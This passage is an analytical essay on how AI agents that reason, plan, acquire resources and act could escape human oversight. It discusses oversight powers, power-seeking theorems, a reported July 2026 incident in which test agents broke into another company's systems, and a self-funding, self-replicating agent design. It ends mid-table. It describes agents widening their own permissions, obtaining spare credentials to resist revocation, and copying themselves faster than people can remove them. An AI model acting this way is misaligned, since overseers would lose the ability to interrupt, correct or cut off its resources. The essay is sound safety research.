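# AI systems that reason, plan, acquire resources and act: how their decision loops could escape external governance, and which separations could prevent it

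## The four functions, the decision loop and external governance

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions, carrying them out and using the results. In most current agents, a large language model chooses the actions, and ordinary software lets it run commands, call outside services and send messages. Because agents can act as well as answer questions, governments and researchers have begun to ask when people might lose the ability to govern them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss of control as a situation where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It adds that experts disagree about how likely and how severe this would be.

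One account of how AI systems could escape external governance is based mostly on what a system can do and what it is connected to, rather than on its motives. On this account, an agent becomes hard to govern from outside when it combines four functions. Reasoning is drawing conclusions from information. Planning is arranging steps toward a goal, including what to do when a step fails. Resource acquisition is obtaining compute (processing capacity), money, credentials, data or labour beyond what the operator first gave the system. Actuation is turning a decision into a change in the world, through software, payments, machines or people.

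*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses a different set of categories, consisting of intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (its drive to pursue goals), and claims that the dangers it describes require all three. Reasoning and planning fall roughly under intelligence, and acquisition and actuation under affordances. Goal-directedness has no counterpart among the four functions, so a list of them can show what a system could do to the position of its overseers, but not whether it would do it.

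Norbert Wiener, the mathematician whose book *Cybernetics* dealt with control and communication in organisms and machines, raised this worry in a Chicago lecture in December 1959, and the journal *Science* printed a version the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the belief that people can always intervene in a machine they have made. The checkers programs of his day could beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of play, but his argument about control applies even to machines that are fast without being clever. If people notice a problem too late, they can't prevent the harm, even when they have a reliable way to stop the machine.

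Wiener distinguished two things an overseer needs, a way to change the machine's course and the information that shows when to use it. He compared lacking this information to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles work but the patient cannot sense their position and so cannot stand. His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Even with a working off switch, the owner may go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

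Wiener therefore concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine because its action is "so fast and irrevocable", they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. The modern threat model starts from the same premise but concerns which arrangements would let people keep interfering.

### The loop and the powers over it

A decision loop is the repeated cycle of observing, deciding, acting and observing the result. An earlier military version is the "observe, orient, decide, act" (OODA) loop, which US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised for fighter pilots. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, an October 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, applies Boyd's loop to AI agents. They are mainly concerned that an adversary may have written what an agent observes. They also remark that the faster the loop runs, the less time anyone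 has to verify what passes through it, which holds even without an adversary.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) borrows an accident-analysis method from safety-critical industries. The method models a controller that acts on a process through actuators and learns the outcome through sensors. The paper points out that an AI system can be both controller and controlled process, since it can control a process while people control it through an outer loop. External governance is the operation of that outer loop, which gives people and institutions outside the agent's own loop the power to see what it does, interrupt it, reverse what it has done and withhold resources from it.

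Seeing means knowing what the agent has done or is about to do while that knowledge is still useful. Interrupting means halting the agent before its next step. Reversing means restoring the earlier state. Withholding means refusing the money, machines or credentials the agent needs for further steps. Unlike the other three, withholding can work when nobody is monitoring the agent, as a spending limit does.

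European law covers the first three functions but not the fourth. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight as it stood in July 2026. Providers of high-risk systems must enable people to monitor the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article does not mention who supplies the system's resources or who may cut them off. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which Barrett and colleagues quote, defines loss of control in terms of the ability to "direct, modify, or shut down" a model, also without mentioning resources. Reversing an output, as Article 14 requires to be possible, does not necessarily reverse a payment that the output has already triggered.

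A stop button is also not enough to create a power of interruption. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how legal systems halt dangerous machinery, treats stopping as an institutional practice that requires someone with the technical means, the authority, sufficient evidence and recognised standing to judge that evidence. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 entries in a public database of AI incidents. Of the 1,213 he kept, about 80 percent involved no stop. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic and physical systems mostly lacked the technical capacity, while cases such as deepfakes and fraud mostly lacked an actor with clear legal authority. The 80 percent figure is not an estimate for agents, because it covers all these kinds of system together and stops became more frequent as autonomy rose.

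### One agent, four functions

In this example, a company runs an online shop on rented cloud servers and gives an agent the job of keeping the shop available. Vendors sell agents like this, so most of the steps below are based on real products.

At first the agent only reasons. It reads measurements and logs, works out why the shop is slow and tells an engineer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its DevOps Agent correlates monitoring data with recent code changes, identifies probable causes and recommends remedies. Microsoft's documentation for its comparable Azure SRE Agent gives the example of a service whose memory use has climbed for two hours to 94 percent with no recent change to the code. A restart fixed the same symptom last time, so the agent suggests a restart. The engineer can still refuse, and there is nothing to undo. But her power to see what is happening weakens, because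 she now reads a diagnosis instead of the logs. Wiener noticed this effect too. He wrote that automation takes from designers and operators an effective understanding of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

Then the agent begins to plan. It proposes to move customers to spare servers, enlarge the main ones, restart them, test the result and undo the changes if the test fails. Engineers may still carry out every step by hand, but the power to interrupt has weakened. Whoever approves the whole plan approves its later steps before anyone has seen the conditions they will run under, and stopping midway can leave the shop split between two sets of machines. Perez describes the same difficulty in chemical plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so the law requires an orderly shutdown.

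With actuation, the agent carries out the plan itself. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) distinguishes decisions that advise, decisions that open or close a gate for some other process, and decisions that take effect directly. The agent can now make the third kind. This weakens the power to reverse more than any other power, because a bad suggestion can be discarded without harm, while a restart cuts off customers in the middle of a purchase.

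Microsoft's safeguards only partly protect people's power to interrupt the agent. According to Microsoft, the agent never runs commands that delete or remove anything, and the system logs each action with its trigger and result. In Review mode, the agent also waits for a person to press Approve, but Microsoft's page on these modes says this applies only to operations on the cloud infrastructure. Unless the customer adds further controls, the agent sends emails and chat messages without approval, based on its own reasoning and the customer's standing instructions, even though a sent email is harder to take back than a restart. Review is the default for the agent as a whole, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts at once and reports afterwards.

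The last function is resource acquisition. When traffic grows, the agent rents larger machines without asking. Microsoft lists commands available to its agent that include resizing a server and creating a role assignment, which gives an account a set of permissions. Only the permissions on the agent's own identity limit what it can do. Those begin at read access, and an agent that lacks a right must ask to borrow a user's. Microsoft specifies that only an administrator can lend it, so the company can still refuse. But if someone tired of approving requests gives the agent's identity the right to assign roles across the whole account, the agent could widen its own permissions, and the company would have given away its power to refuse. Shu and Wei call this self-expansion authority, the power of a system to increase its own capability, permissions, connections or number of copies without outside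 approval.

Pairing each function with one weakened power is a rule of thumb. An agent with broad enough permissions could also stop the logging, and people would then be unable to see what it was doing, for a cause unrelated to its reasoning. The order matters more than the exact pairs because, until the last step, the company can fall back on refusing to pay or grant access, which requires neither insight into the agent nor quick reactions.

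### When the money runs out

Agents can also get out of control in a more ordinary way, familiar to their operators, by getting stuck in a loop. For example, an agent requests a new server, the request fails because the data centre is full, and the agent keeps retrying until someone notices the bill. *Runaway Loop (AI)*, a glossary entry from PointGuard AI, which sells protection against such faults, lists retry storms, plans that endlessly generate further plans, and cost spirals. It warns that an agent may execute thousands of harmful operations before a person notices.

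The retry fault is expensive, but it stops when the money runs out. It is a different problem from an unbounded decision loop, whose scale depends on its own results and which no outside party can cap or stop in time.

A formal model makes the difference exact. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, treats a run as a series of at most K attempts, where K is the retry budget. Each attempt ends in approved completion, in a safe stop, in an action that takes effect outside the agent's permitted scope (a "scope escape"), or in another attempt. Let e be the chance of a scope escape on any one attempt and h the chance that the attempt ends the run in any of the three ways. If both stay constant, the chance of an escape within the budget is

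F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of escape and a 1 percent chance of completion, and there are no safe stops, the probability of escape over ten attempts is 9.2 percent. If both chances are 10 percent, it is 44.6 percent. A budget of K attempts therefore limits how long an agent can continue but does not guarantee that it won't escape within those attempts, and a larger K never lowers the risk.

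Somebody outside the run fixes K throughout this calculation, as Bouke's method for estimating the probabilities from logs requires. If the shop's agent can raise its own spending limit, K depends on what the agent did in earlier attempts, and the formula no longer applies. This also removes the outer limit that kept the retry fault finite, though whether the loop would actually grow depends on how much each round brings in compared with what it costs.

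Published tests are poorly suited to distinguishing a retry fault from an unbounded loop. Bouke found that 79 of 102 agent safety evaluations did not distinguish an exhausted budget from failure. Only 20 recorded both whether the agent had overstepped and whether it had stopped safely. Thirteen of 22 incident reports from January 2025 to September 2026 involved agents that continued when they might have stopped. Retry faults also cause this behavior, so the count does not show how close any of these agents came to an unbounded loop.

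### Several agents acting as one

The company in the example might never give all four functions to one agent. It could buy a monitoring agent from one supplier, a purchasing agent from another and a deployment agent from a third, each with modest permissions. If the monitoring agent's alerts trigger purchases, and each purchase triggers a deployment that produces new alerts, the three together reason, plan, acquire and act. They form a coupled cluster, which is a group of AI systems that exchange information or resources so closely that they act as one. Inspecting any single agent's permissions would not reveal the cluster.

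Each of the four powers has to work on the whole cluster. One agent's log records only part of what happened. Stopping the activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere, which Perez regards as a central difficulty of agentic AI. The next agent may undo a repair to one agent's work, and an agent that the company denies a budget can get it through another agent.

Adding agents makes it more likely that at least one will escape its scope, even if they share nothing. In Bouke's model, if each of N independent agents has probability F of a scope escape, at least one escapes with probability 1 − (1 − F)^N. For ten agents at 9.2 percent each, that is about 62 percent. Sharing findings could raise the risk further, since the other agents wouldn't have to search for what one has already found, but it might also help them finish the permitted task sooner. Bouke therefore treats the idea that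 shared findings act like one larger budget as a hypothesis to test. Barrett and colleagues excluded multi-agent systems from their analysis.

The one large case occurred in July 2026, during an internal test by the developer OpenAI. Some 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. As Perez recounts, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The first public account described a single system that had strayed in pursuit of its test objective, and the public believed this for some weeks, until reports in August corrected it. This is fair evidence that a cluster of agents can present outsiders with the same problem as a single system. It is weaker evidence of an unbounded loop,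 because Hugging Face stopped the intrusion.

### What agents do in late 2026

Reasoning and planning are ordinary commercial features. InfoQ (2026), in an April report on the general release of Amazon's DevOps Agent, quotes a description of the agent as starting to investigate as soon as an alarm goes off, without a person prompting it. AWS advertises agents that work for hours or days without constant intervention, though this is the seller's own claim. Actuation is also sold commercially. Microsoft's agent changes live systems if the customer allows it, and the company recommends watching its proposals for two to four weeks before switching the familiar ones to Autonomous.

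Resource acquisition is less developed in these products. Microsoft's agent can create and enlarge machines, but only at the customer's expense and within roles the customer has assigned, so it is far from a system that pays for its own computing. The July intrusion did involve access that nobody had granted, but it happened in a test with reduced safeguards. It is harder to establish how much authority companies give their agents in daily use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that agents are rapidly becoming more powerful and more common in an industry that generally lacks transparency and standard safety practices, so outsiders can hardly know how many customers have turned off the approval step or let an agent assign roles.

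## Why the combination is thought more dangerous than any one function

None of the four functions is new. Navigation software plans, trading programs buy and sell without human approval, and thermostats act on what they measure. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) acknowledge that earlier AI systems could already learn, plan, act and work at scale, but they argue that general-purpose models have made these functions easier to connect. A system can use retrieved information to support a plan, carry an early result into a later step through its memory, and use tools to turn a proposed step into an effect outside the computer.

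In the online shop, an engineer could refuse a restart as long as the agent only diagnosed faults, but once a diagnosis triggers the restart directly, nobody has the chance to refuse. This is the simplest argument for treating the combination as a danger in its own right, and it holds whatever goals the system has. But it doesn't establish which functions must be combined, or whether all of them must be present for harm to occur, and researchers disagree on both.

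### Which properties have to meet

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) identifies three properties of the kind of system that could permanently disempower humanity. The first is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. The second is agentic planning, which means using a model of the world to make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. The third is strategic awareness, which means that this model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

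Requiring strategic awareness excludes many systems. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as an agentic planner, but it models only the board, so it cannot represent how extra computing power or a blocked shutdown would affect its chances of winning. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is excluded for a different reason, because it doesn't choose the plan in order to advance an objective.

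Carlsmith does not require any particular means of acting, so a system that can only answer questions may qualify. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues do require that a system have some means of acting, which they call affordances. Their example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost wholly paralysed and so has zero affordances, however intelligent they may be. But they also think that a system on an isolated computer keeps some affordances as long as it can talk to its operators, so their account is closer to Carlsmith's than the example suggests.

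Goal-directedness is the third property in Bengio's account, alongside intelligence and affordances. It means that a system prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to match its probabilities to the data has no such preference, but it gains one if developers give one class double weight in training. Bengio and colleagues infer that removing any one of the three properties would mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk. Because each property comes in degrees, they restrict two in their proposal for a non-agentic system called Scientist AI.

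Their own examples weaken this inference. They note that a model that only predicts human text has no goals, but anyone can write a goal into its prompt and connect software that carries out its output. The deployed system is then goal-directed even though the model hasn't changed. Carlsmith similarly finds that a set of modules can plan together even if none of them plans alone. The absence of a property therefore protects people only if the whole system lacks it.

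Sienicki and Sienicki list five dimensions for a system that acts by itself. They are capability (C), autonomy (A), access (X), persistence (P) and strategic competence (S). Autonomy is the freedom to select and execute steps with little human intervention, while access covers the channels through which the system can affect anything. Persistence means that activity continues beyond one interaction, through memory or scheduled tasks for example. Strategic competence is the ability to anticipate how people and other systems will respond, and to adapt. They write the potential for consequential action as

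Π = g(C, A, X, P, S)

and leave the function g unspecified. No observation could contradict an equation like that, so it is a list of things to investigate and little more. What they deny about it is more useful. They do not assume that every factor must be high, or that raising one always raises the danger. A system with hardly any autonomy can help a malicious user, and one brief action can do lasting damage without any persistence. They say outright that the five dimensions are not a checklist. This conflicts less than it seems to with Bengio's claim that all three properties are required, because that claim concerns loss of control and a malicious user is a different route to harm.

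None of these accounts lists resource acquisition separately. Carlsmith treats it as something a system with his three properties would tend to do. Sienicki and Sienicki treat access mainly as a feature of the deployment and place resource allocation under strategic competence. Acquisition is worth listing separately because it can increase everything else on the lists. Compute can improve capability, credentials widen access, and a second copy on another machine makes the activity more persistent. An assessment made on the day of deployment therefore stays accurate only as long as the agent cannot acquire more resources.

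### Control by itself

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives the only account of the four with a definite formula. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, calls it the competence circuit:

competence = IKC + KC + C

Intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) each range from 0 to 1. Luuk defines intelligence narrowly, as how well a system picks out hypotheses that pass a test, compared with another system with the same knowledge and computing budget. Knowledge is the task-relevant information the system has and can use. Control is the set of actions the system can carry out with its present permissions, tools and physical access. The first term of the sum stands for discovery, the second for following a known recipe, and the third for the direct effect of having control at all.

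Three hypothetical systems illustrate the formula. The first is a highly capable adviser with no access (I = 0.9, K = 0.9, C = 0). The second is a crude controller with full access (I = 0.1, K = 0.1, C = 1). The third combines the adviser's capability with the controller's access (I = 0.9, K = 0.9, C = 1).

| System | IKC | KC | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant adviser, no access | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
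| Crude controller, full access | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 | 1.11 |
| Both together | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 | 2.71 |

The adviser and the controller score a total of 1.11 when separate and 2.71 when combined, an increase of 1.60. Setting the adviser's control (C) to zero is artificial, since an adviser whom people listen to has some control through them. With C at 0.05, the adviser scores 0.14.

Harm does not require the combination of functions. The controller gets almost its whole score from the standalone C term at the end of the formula. Luuk gives the example of leaders of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state and did enormous harm with little understanding of economics or public health, because they commanded its budgets, personnel and coercive institutions. In the shop, a badly written script with permission to delete every database could ruin the company without any reasoning.

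The sizes of the numbers are much less reliable. Luuk bases the formula on four assumptions: intelligence achieves little without relevant knowledge, knowledge achieves next to nothing without control, control can have large effects without understanding, and a recipe can substitute for intelligence. Many other formulas satisfy all four. Multiplying the first term by 100 (100 × IKC + KC + C), for example, gives the adviser with a control score of 0.05 a total of 4.1 and the crude controller only 2.1, which reverses their order. Luuk allows for other functional forms and calls the sum an accounting device, not a calibrated law. The formula therefore cannot support the ranking in the paper's title, which puts control and knowledge before intelligence. It also can't prove that control is dangerous by itself, since that is one of the four assumptions, but the historical cases establish this without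 the formula.

A system can do harm with control alone, but it needs most of the combination to resist correction and so escape governance. Carlsmith contrasts AI systems that seek power with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A system that seeks no more power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it will not try to keep that power when people step in. The crude controller is like the contamination. After it deletes the databases, the company revokes its rights, and the script does nothing to prevent that. A system that also reasons, plans and acquires might have foreseen the revocation and obtained a second set of credentials.

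A sum of three products cannot represent that kind of foresight, because it describes one moment. Luuk acknowledges that the formula leaves out the order of events and adds a chain of conditions for a fast catastrophe: a superintelligent system exists, it already has or quickly acquires the critical knowledge, it quickly converts that knowledge into decisive control, the knowledge and control together enable it to cause a catastrophe, and that ability is soon misused. These conditions are jointly sufficient but not necessary, since a catastrophe could also happen slowly or by accident. Luuk emphasizes the conversion of knowledge into control most. He argues that a system might talk one employee into almost anything and still fail if the decisive permission requires several people to confirm it through separate channels.

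### Luuk's simulation

To test how far intelligence can speed a system up, Luuk simulated a search through 100 dimensions, each standing for a hypothesis about the world. The simulated agent picks a hypothesis, spends a fixed amount of time testing it, and either gains something or wastes the time. Some hypotheses become available only after the agent has confirmed others. In most scenarios Luuk also mixed in hypotheses that could never succeed, up to nine for each of the 100. Luuk represented intelligence as β, the probability that the agent picks the best available hypothesis instead of picking at random. Luuk ran each of six scenarios 100 times at each of five levels of intelligence, for a total of 3,000 runs.

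If a share r of the available hypotheses would succeed, an agent picks a successful one with probability β + (1 − β)r. A more intelligent agent (β₁) is therefore faster than a less intelligent one (β₀) by the factor

M = [β₁ + (1 − β₁)r] / [β₀ + (1 − β₀)r].

When every hypothesis succeeds, r is 1 and intelligence brings no advantage. As r falls towards zero, the advantage M rises towards a ceiling of β₁/β₀. Luuk sets β at 0.1 for a "regular" agent and 0.9 for a "superintelligent" one, which gives a ceiling of 9. The simulated advantage ranged from 1.8 to 8.9. When the superintelligent agent is compared with an almost random searcher, whose β is 0.0009, the ceiling is 1,000, and the largest observed advantage was 82.4.

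The ceiling depends entirely on where one places people on the scale, not on how hard the problem is. No measurement puts people at 0.1, and at 0.009, another of Luuk's levels, the ceiling is 100. The scale also covers only the choice among hypotheses already available. The model assumes a fixed testing time, which Luuk describes as its strongest structural commitment, so it does not cover an agent that invents a faster way to test hypotheses.

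The average times to finish in four of the scenarios show the other two results.

| Scenario | Random (β = 0.0009) | Regular (β = 0.1) | Superintelligent (β = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 814 | 90.3 | 10.5 |
| Digital, with authorisation | 927 | 146 | 51.5 |
| Physical | 80,626 | 8,753 | 979 |
| Physical, with authorisation | 79,062 | 10,093 | 1,846 |

Even an agent that always chooses perfectly (β = 1) needed 902 units of time in the physical domain and 9.4 in the digital one, about 95 times as long. Luuk had set a physical test to take 100 units and a digital test to take 1, so the simulated gap mostly reflects that assumption. The underlying point is still sound, because thinking harder does not make a chemical react faster, whereas an agent that only needs to try out software can run its tests at computer speed. Luuk accepts that his case for slow progress is weakest in purely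 digital settings, which is where agents now work.

For the scenarios with authorisation, Luuk chose ten hypotheses on which many others depended and added a delay to each, equal to 20 times the normal time in the digital domain and 5 times in the physical domain. In the digital domain, the superintelligent agent's lead over the random agent then fell from 77.2 times to 18.0 times, and its lead over the regular agent fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. In the physical domain, its lead over the random agent fell from 82.4 times to 42.8 times. Luuk concludes that mandatory authorisation holds back the most intelligent agents disproportionately. They waste so little time on failures that waiting for authorisation makes up most of the time they do spend, and they also leave the steps that need authorisation until the end.

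The absolute times are less reassuring than the ratios. The superintelligent agent finishes in 51.5 units even when it needs authorisation, while the regular agent takes 90.3 units when it faces no barriers. Authorisation in this model also only delays the agent, because it is never refused. Luuk assumes that "no amount of intelligence can bypass" these delays, so the simulation measures how much waiting slows an agent but cannot show whether a capable agent would wait.

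Luuk takes up that objection in his discussion. He agrees that if every complex system contains a flaw that leads to decisive authority, and a superintelligence will find it, then safety based on control is futile and only alignment, meaning giving the system the right goals, remains. He replies that superintelligence alone does not guarantee that an agent will gain such authority. The agent would have to locate the flaw, obtain the information and permissions needed to exploit it, and act before the defenders respond, and each of these depends on the particular system. That reply is fair, but it makes the answer depend on the details of real systems, and the paper contains no data on any. Luuk asks other researchers to test his results on deployed agents.

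His advice rests more on the chain of conditions than on the simulation. He says developers should limit models to advising by default and require approval for autonomous actions, while operators should divide up critical knowledge and put "physics in the loop", such as physical keys. He rejects limiting intelligence as the main safeguard because nobody could reduce a running system's intelligence in time during a fast escalation, and in a slow one limits on control and knowledge would have time to work. He also says commercial pressure works against these measures, because customers want agents with broad permissions and approval steps cause delays.

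### Why resources help with most goals

Luuk's chain takes misuse as given and doesn't explain why a system would try to gain control. The usual answer goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that advanced systems with very different goals would share some intermediate aims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2014, and Carlsmith reports Bostrom's list of these aims: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

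Suppose the shop's agent has the single goal of keeping the shop available. More servers would help, but a standing right to rent servers would help more, as would staying switched on during a sale. If the goal were instead the lowest running costs or the fastest deliveries, the servers might no longer be worth having, but wide permissions and continued operation still would be. Carlsmith argues that the more options a system has, the more likely it is that one of them leads to an outcome it prefers.

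Carlsmith notes that a system with a harmless goal has the same incentive to gain power, but its goal can specify which ways of gaining it are acceptable. The danger comes from systems whose objectives are wrong in some respect and which can work out that more power would serve those objectives. He calls the expectation that such systems will seek power in unintended ways "instrumental convergence", and he presents it as an empirical claim that could turn out false. As an early example, he cites a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI set up between two teams of simulated agents. The hiders scored for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps, which earned them nothing directly. Carlsmith adds that the researchers were not discouraging this behaviour and seem to have designed the game to see whether it would appear.

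If the incentive is real, months of cooperation from a weak agent under tight limits would be poor evidence that the limits are safe to remove. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system determined to preserve itself, but unable to overpower people, could make a deal with them that benefits both sides. The deal would probably hold only until the system had acquired what it needed to win a conflict. On that view, acquiring resources changes which behaviour serves the agent's goals, as well as what the agent is able to do.

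Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the options argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, using Markov decision processes. In this standard model, an agent moves between states, its action determines the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function assigns a value to each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes reward. The power of a state is roughly how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over the goals it might have.

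A small example shows why options matter. An agent must choose between two doors. The first leads only to shutdown. The second leads to three other final states, and the agent can pick any one of them and stay there forever. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, each giving a different reward function. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them, and a state behind the second door has it in the other 18. The best policy therefore avoids shutdown for three-quarters of these reward functions, although none includes a separate reward for survival.

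The general theorem uses a symmetry instead of counting doors. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates it this way: if the futures open from one state contain a copy of the futures open from another, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. "Most" means that, for any probability distribution over reward functions, if we shuffle which states receive which rewards, at least as many shuffles favour the state with more options as favour the other. A second result is that if two actions lead into regions the agent will not otherwise reach, and the first region contains a copy of the second, moving into the first tends to be optimal.

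Turner and colleagues first proved that, in a toy environment, at least half of the shuffled versions of every reward function favour avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to at least three-quarters for the same environment, confirming that the tendency can be stronger when there is more symmetry. It also suggests that dying immediately in Pac-Man would be the best strategy under perhaps only one reward function in a million.

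### What the theorems leave open

The first limit of these results is that the theorems count all reward functions in a shuffled set equally, but developers don't draw goals at random. A programmer who wanted Pac-Man to die at once could write that reward function in a line. Similarly, developers could give the shop's agent a heavy penalty for every unapproved purchase, and they could not infer from a theorem about most goals what the agent would do with that one. The difficulty is in stating such a penalty without gaps and training the agent to respect it, which the theorems do not address.

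A second limit is that the theorem fits purchases of resources less well than it fits shutdown, which leaves very few futures open. An agent that has spent its budget on servers can no longer spend that money on something else, so its futures after the purchase need not contain a copy of those it gave up. Free credentials that close off no options come closer to the theorem's conditions than rented machines do. The step from "more options" to "more resources" is therefore plausible in many cases, but each case needs its own argument.

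The most common objection is that the theorems concern optimal policies, while the behaviour that training produces in real agents may be far from the best way to collect reward. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the results do not establish that learned systems will follow such policies, or that every capable AI system will seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which includes the theorems as a chapter, defends optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalise "highly intelligent agents" and extends the theory to learned policies in the next chapter. The extension relies on decision-makers being retargetable, which means roughly that changing their parameters can point them at different outcomes. This answers part of the objection, because such a system need not be optimal. The counting problem remains, because a result about most parameter settings does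 not show which settings training will select.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on optimality or the theorems. He assumes only that a system plans, that power would serve its objective, and that its model of the world is good enough to show this. But he also describes how such a system might not seek power. An AI system running an electricity grid might, because of a fault in its objective, try to send electricity only to town A. More computing power might help it do this, but it never considers plans for getting more. Training could produce such a system, since developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they observe. Carlsmith would call this great news, but he doubts that it would be easy to achieve, because the system would have to understand the world broadly, pursue a faulty objective with skill, and consistently skip the plans that would serve that objective best.

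Critics also point out that most people plan well and do not try to take over anything. Carlsmith answers that their circumstances explain a lot of this. Few people devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, because it is hard and unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Others object that evolution selected for ambition in humans and that nobody needs to select for it in machines. Carlsmith thinks this objection often misses the argument, which rests on the usefulness of power and not on any inherited drive, but he accepts a stronger version, that developers can actively train against power-seeking, which evolution never did.

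The comparison with the cheque is also of practical use to an overseer. If circumstances matter as much as Carlsmith thinks, the same agent might leave resources alone while they are hard to get and take them once a careless administrator has made them easy to get. He considers this part of the argument among the most likely to mislead, because words such as "planning" and "objective" may fit real systems only loosely. The theorems cannot show how well these words fit, so the evidence has to come from observing what trained agents do when unapproved resources are available.

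## When a decision loop can grow without an outside limit

An agent's activity can grow without an outside limit only if each round produces the resources for a larger next round, so an agent that takes every resource within its reach may still stop growing. If the shop's agent rented all the servers its permissions allowed, the company would get a large bill and the growth would end there, because idle servers bring in no money to rent more. The condition is much narrower than an incentive to gain power, and researchers can measure parts of it.

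### Open loops, closed loops and growth

Control engineers call a system open-loop when its inputs do not depend on its outputs, and closed-loop when its outputs feed back into its inputs. A lawn sprinkler on a timer is open-loop, so it runs even in the rain. A sprinkler with a moisture sensor is closed-loop, because the water it releases changes the reading that determines whether it runs again.

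*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an online essay, applies this distinction to AI. An open-loop system may carry out a plan very well, but it cannot change the plan in response to the results. Somebody else has to improve it and can judge whether the improvement is a good idea. A closed-loop system can improve without that person. The author therefore favours a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, especially AI systems that improve themselves or train others, and guesses that this would make people perhaps 20 percent safer.

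The author concedes that the line is hard to draw. Two open-loop systems can form a closed loop together, and a language model whose training has ended can still change its behaviour through its memory. A more serious difficulty, raised in a reader's comment on the essay, is that manufacturers have used closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s. These controllers adapt constantly, but engineers limit the rate, direction and size of each adjustment. Feedback alone, which even a thermostat has, therefore does not produce growth.

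Growth depends on what each round returns. Let g be the amount a loop gets back for every dollar it spends, and suppose it spends everything it has in each round. After n rounds, a starting sum S has become

S × gⁿ.

If g, the money a loop earns back for each dollar it spends, is 0.9, $100 shrinks to $35 after ten rounds, and the loop's total spending never exceeds $1,000. If g is 1.1, the same $100 becomes $259 after ten rounds and keeps growing. A loop with g below 1 can still do harm while the money lasts, but to keep running it needs someone to refill the account, and that person can stop. For an agent stuck in a retry fault, g is zero.

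### The self-sovereign agent

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which g stays above 1 without human help. The paper defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. The researchers, from the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, do not recommend building one, but they claim that someone could soon do so by combining parts that already exist.

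Their design has three loops. In the economic loop, the agent does paid work, receives the money in a wallet that it controls, and spends it on whatever it needs to keep running. It can fund itself if its expected revenue over some period, E[R], at least covers its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

The terms on the right are the costs of inference (running the model), outside tools, rented computers and storage, payment fees, and failed attempts. Because failed attempts add to its costs, an agent that often gets stuck has more trouble funding itself.

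In the replication loop, the agent saves until it can afford another machine, rents one and starts a copy of itself there. The copy can earn money and make further copies. Qu and colleagues say the line of copies persists when new ones come into operation faster than other people remove them:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown.

The adaptation loop deals with changes in the environment, such as platforms rewriting their rules or work that no longer pays. The agent monitors its profits, failures and bans, proposes a change to its strategy or tools, tests it, deploys it, and goes back to the old version if the new one does worse. Qu and colleagues assume that the agent's main goal stays as its developer wrote it, so adaptation in their sense covers only methods.

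They arrange these abilities in four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts, computers and money | End the process or revoke its credentials |
| 2. Self-funded | Holds its own money and covers its costs | Shut down the machine or account it runs on |
| 3. Replicating | Starts copies on other machines and transfers its memory and keys to them | Remove copies faster than new ones appear |
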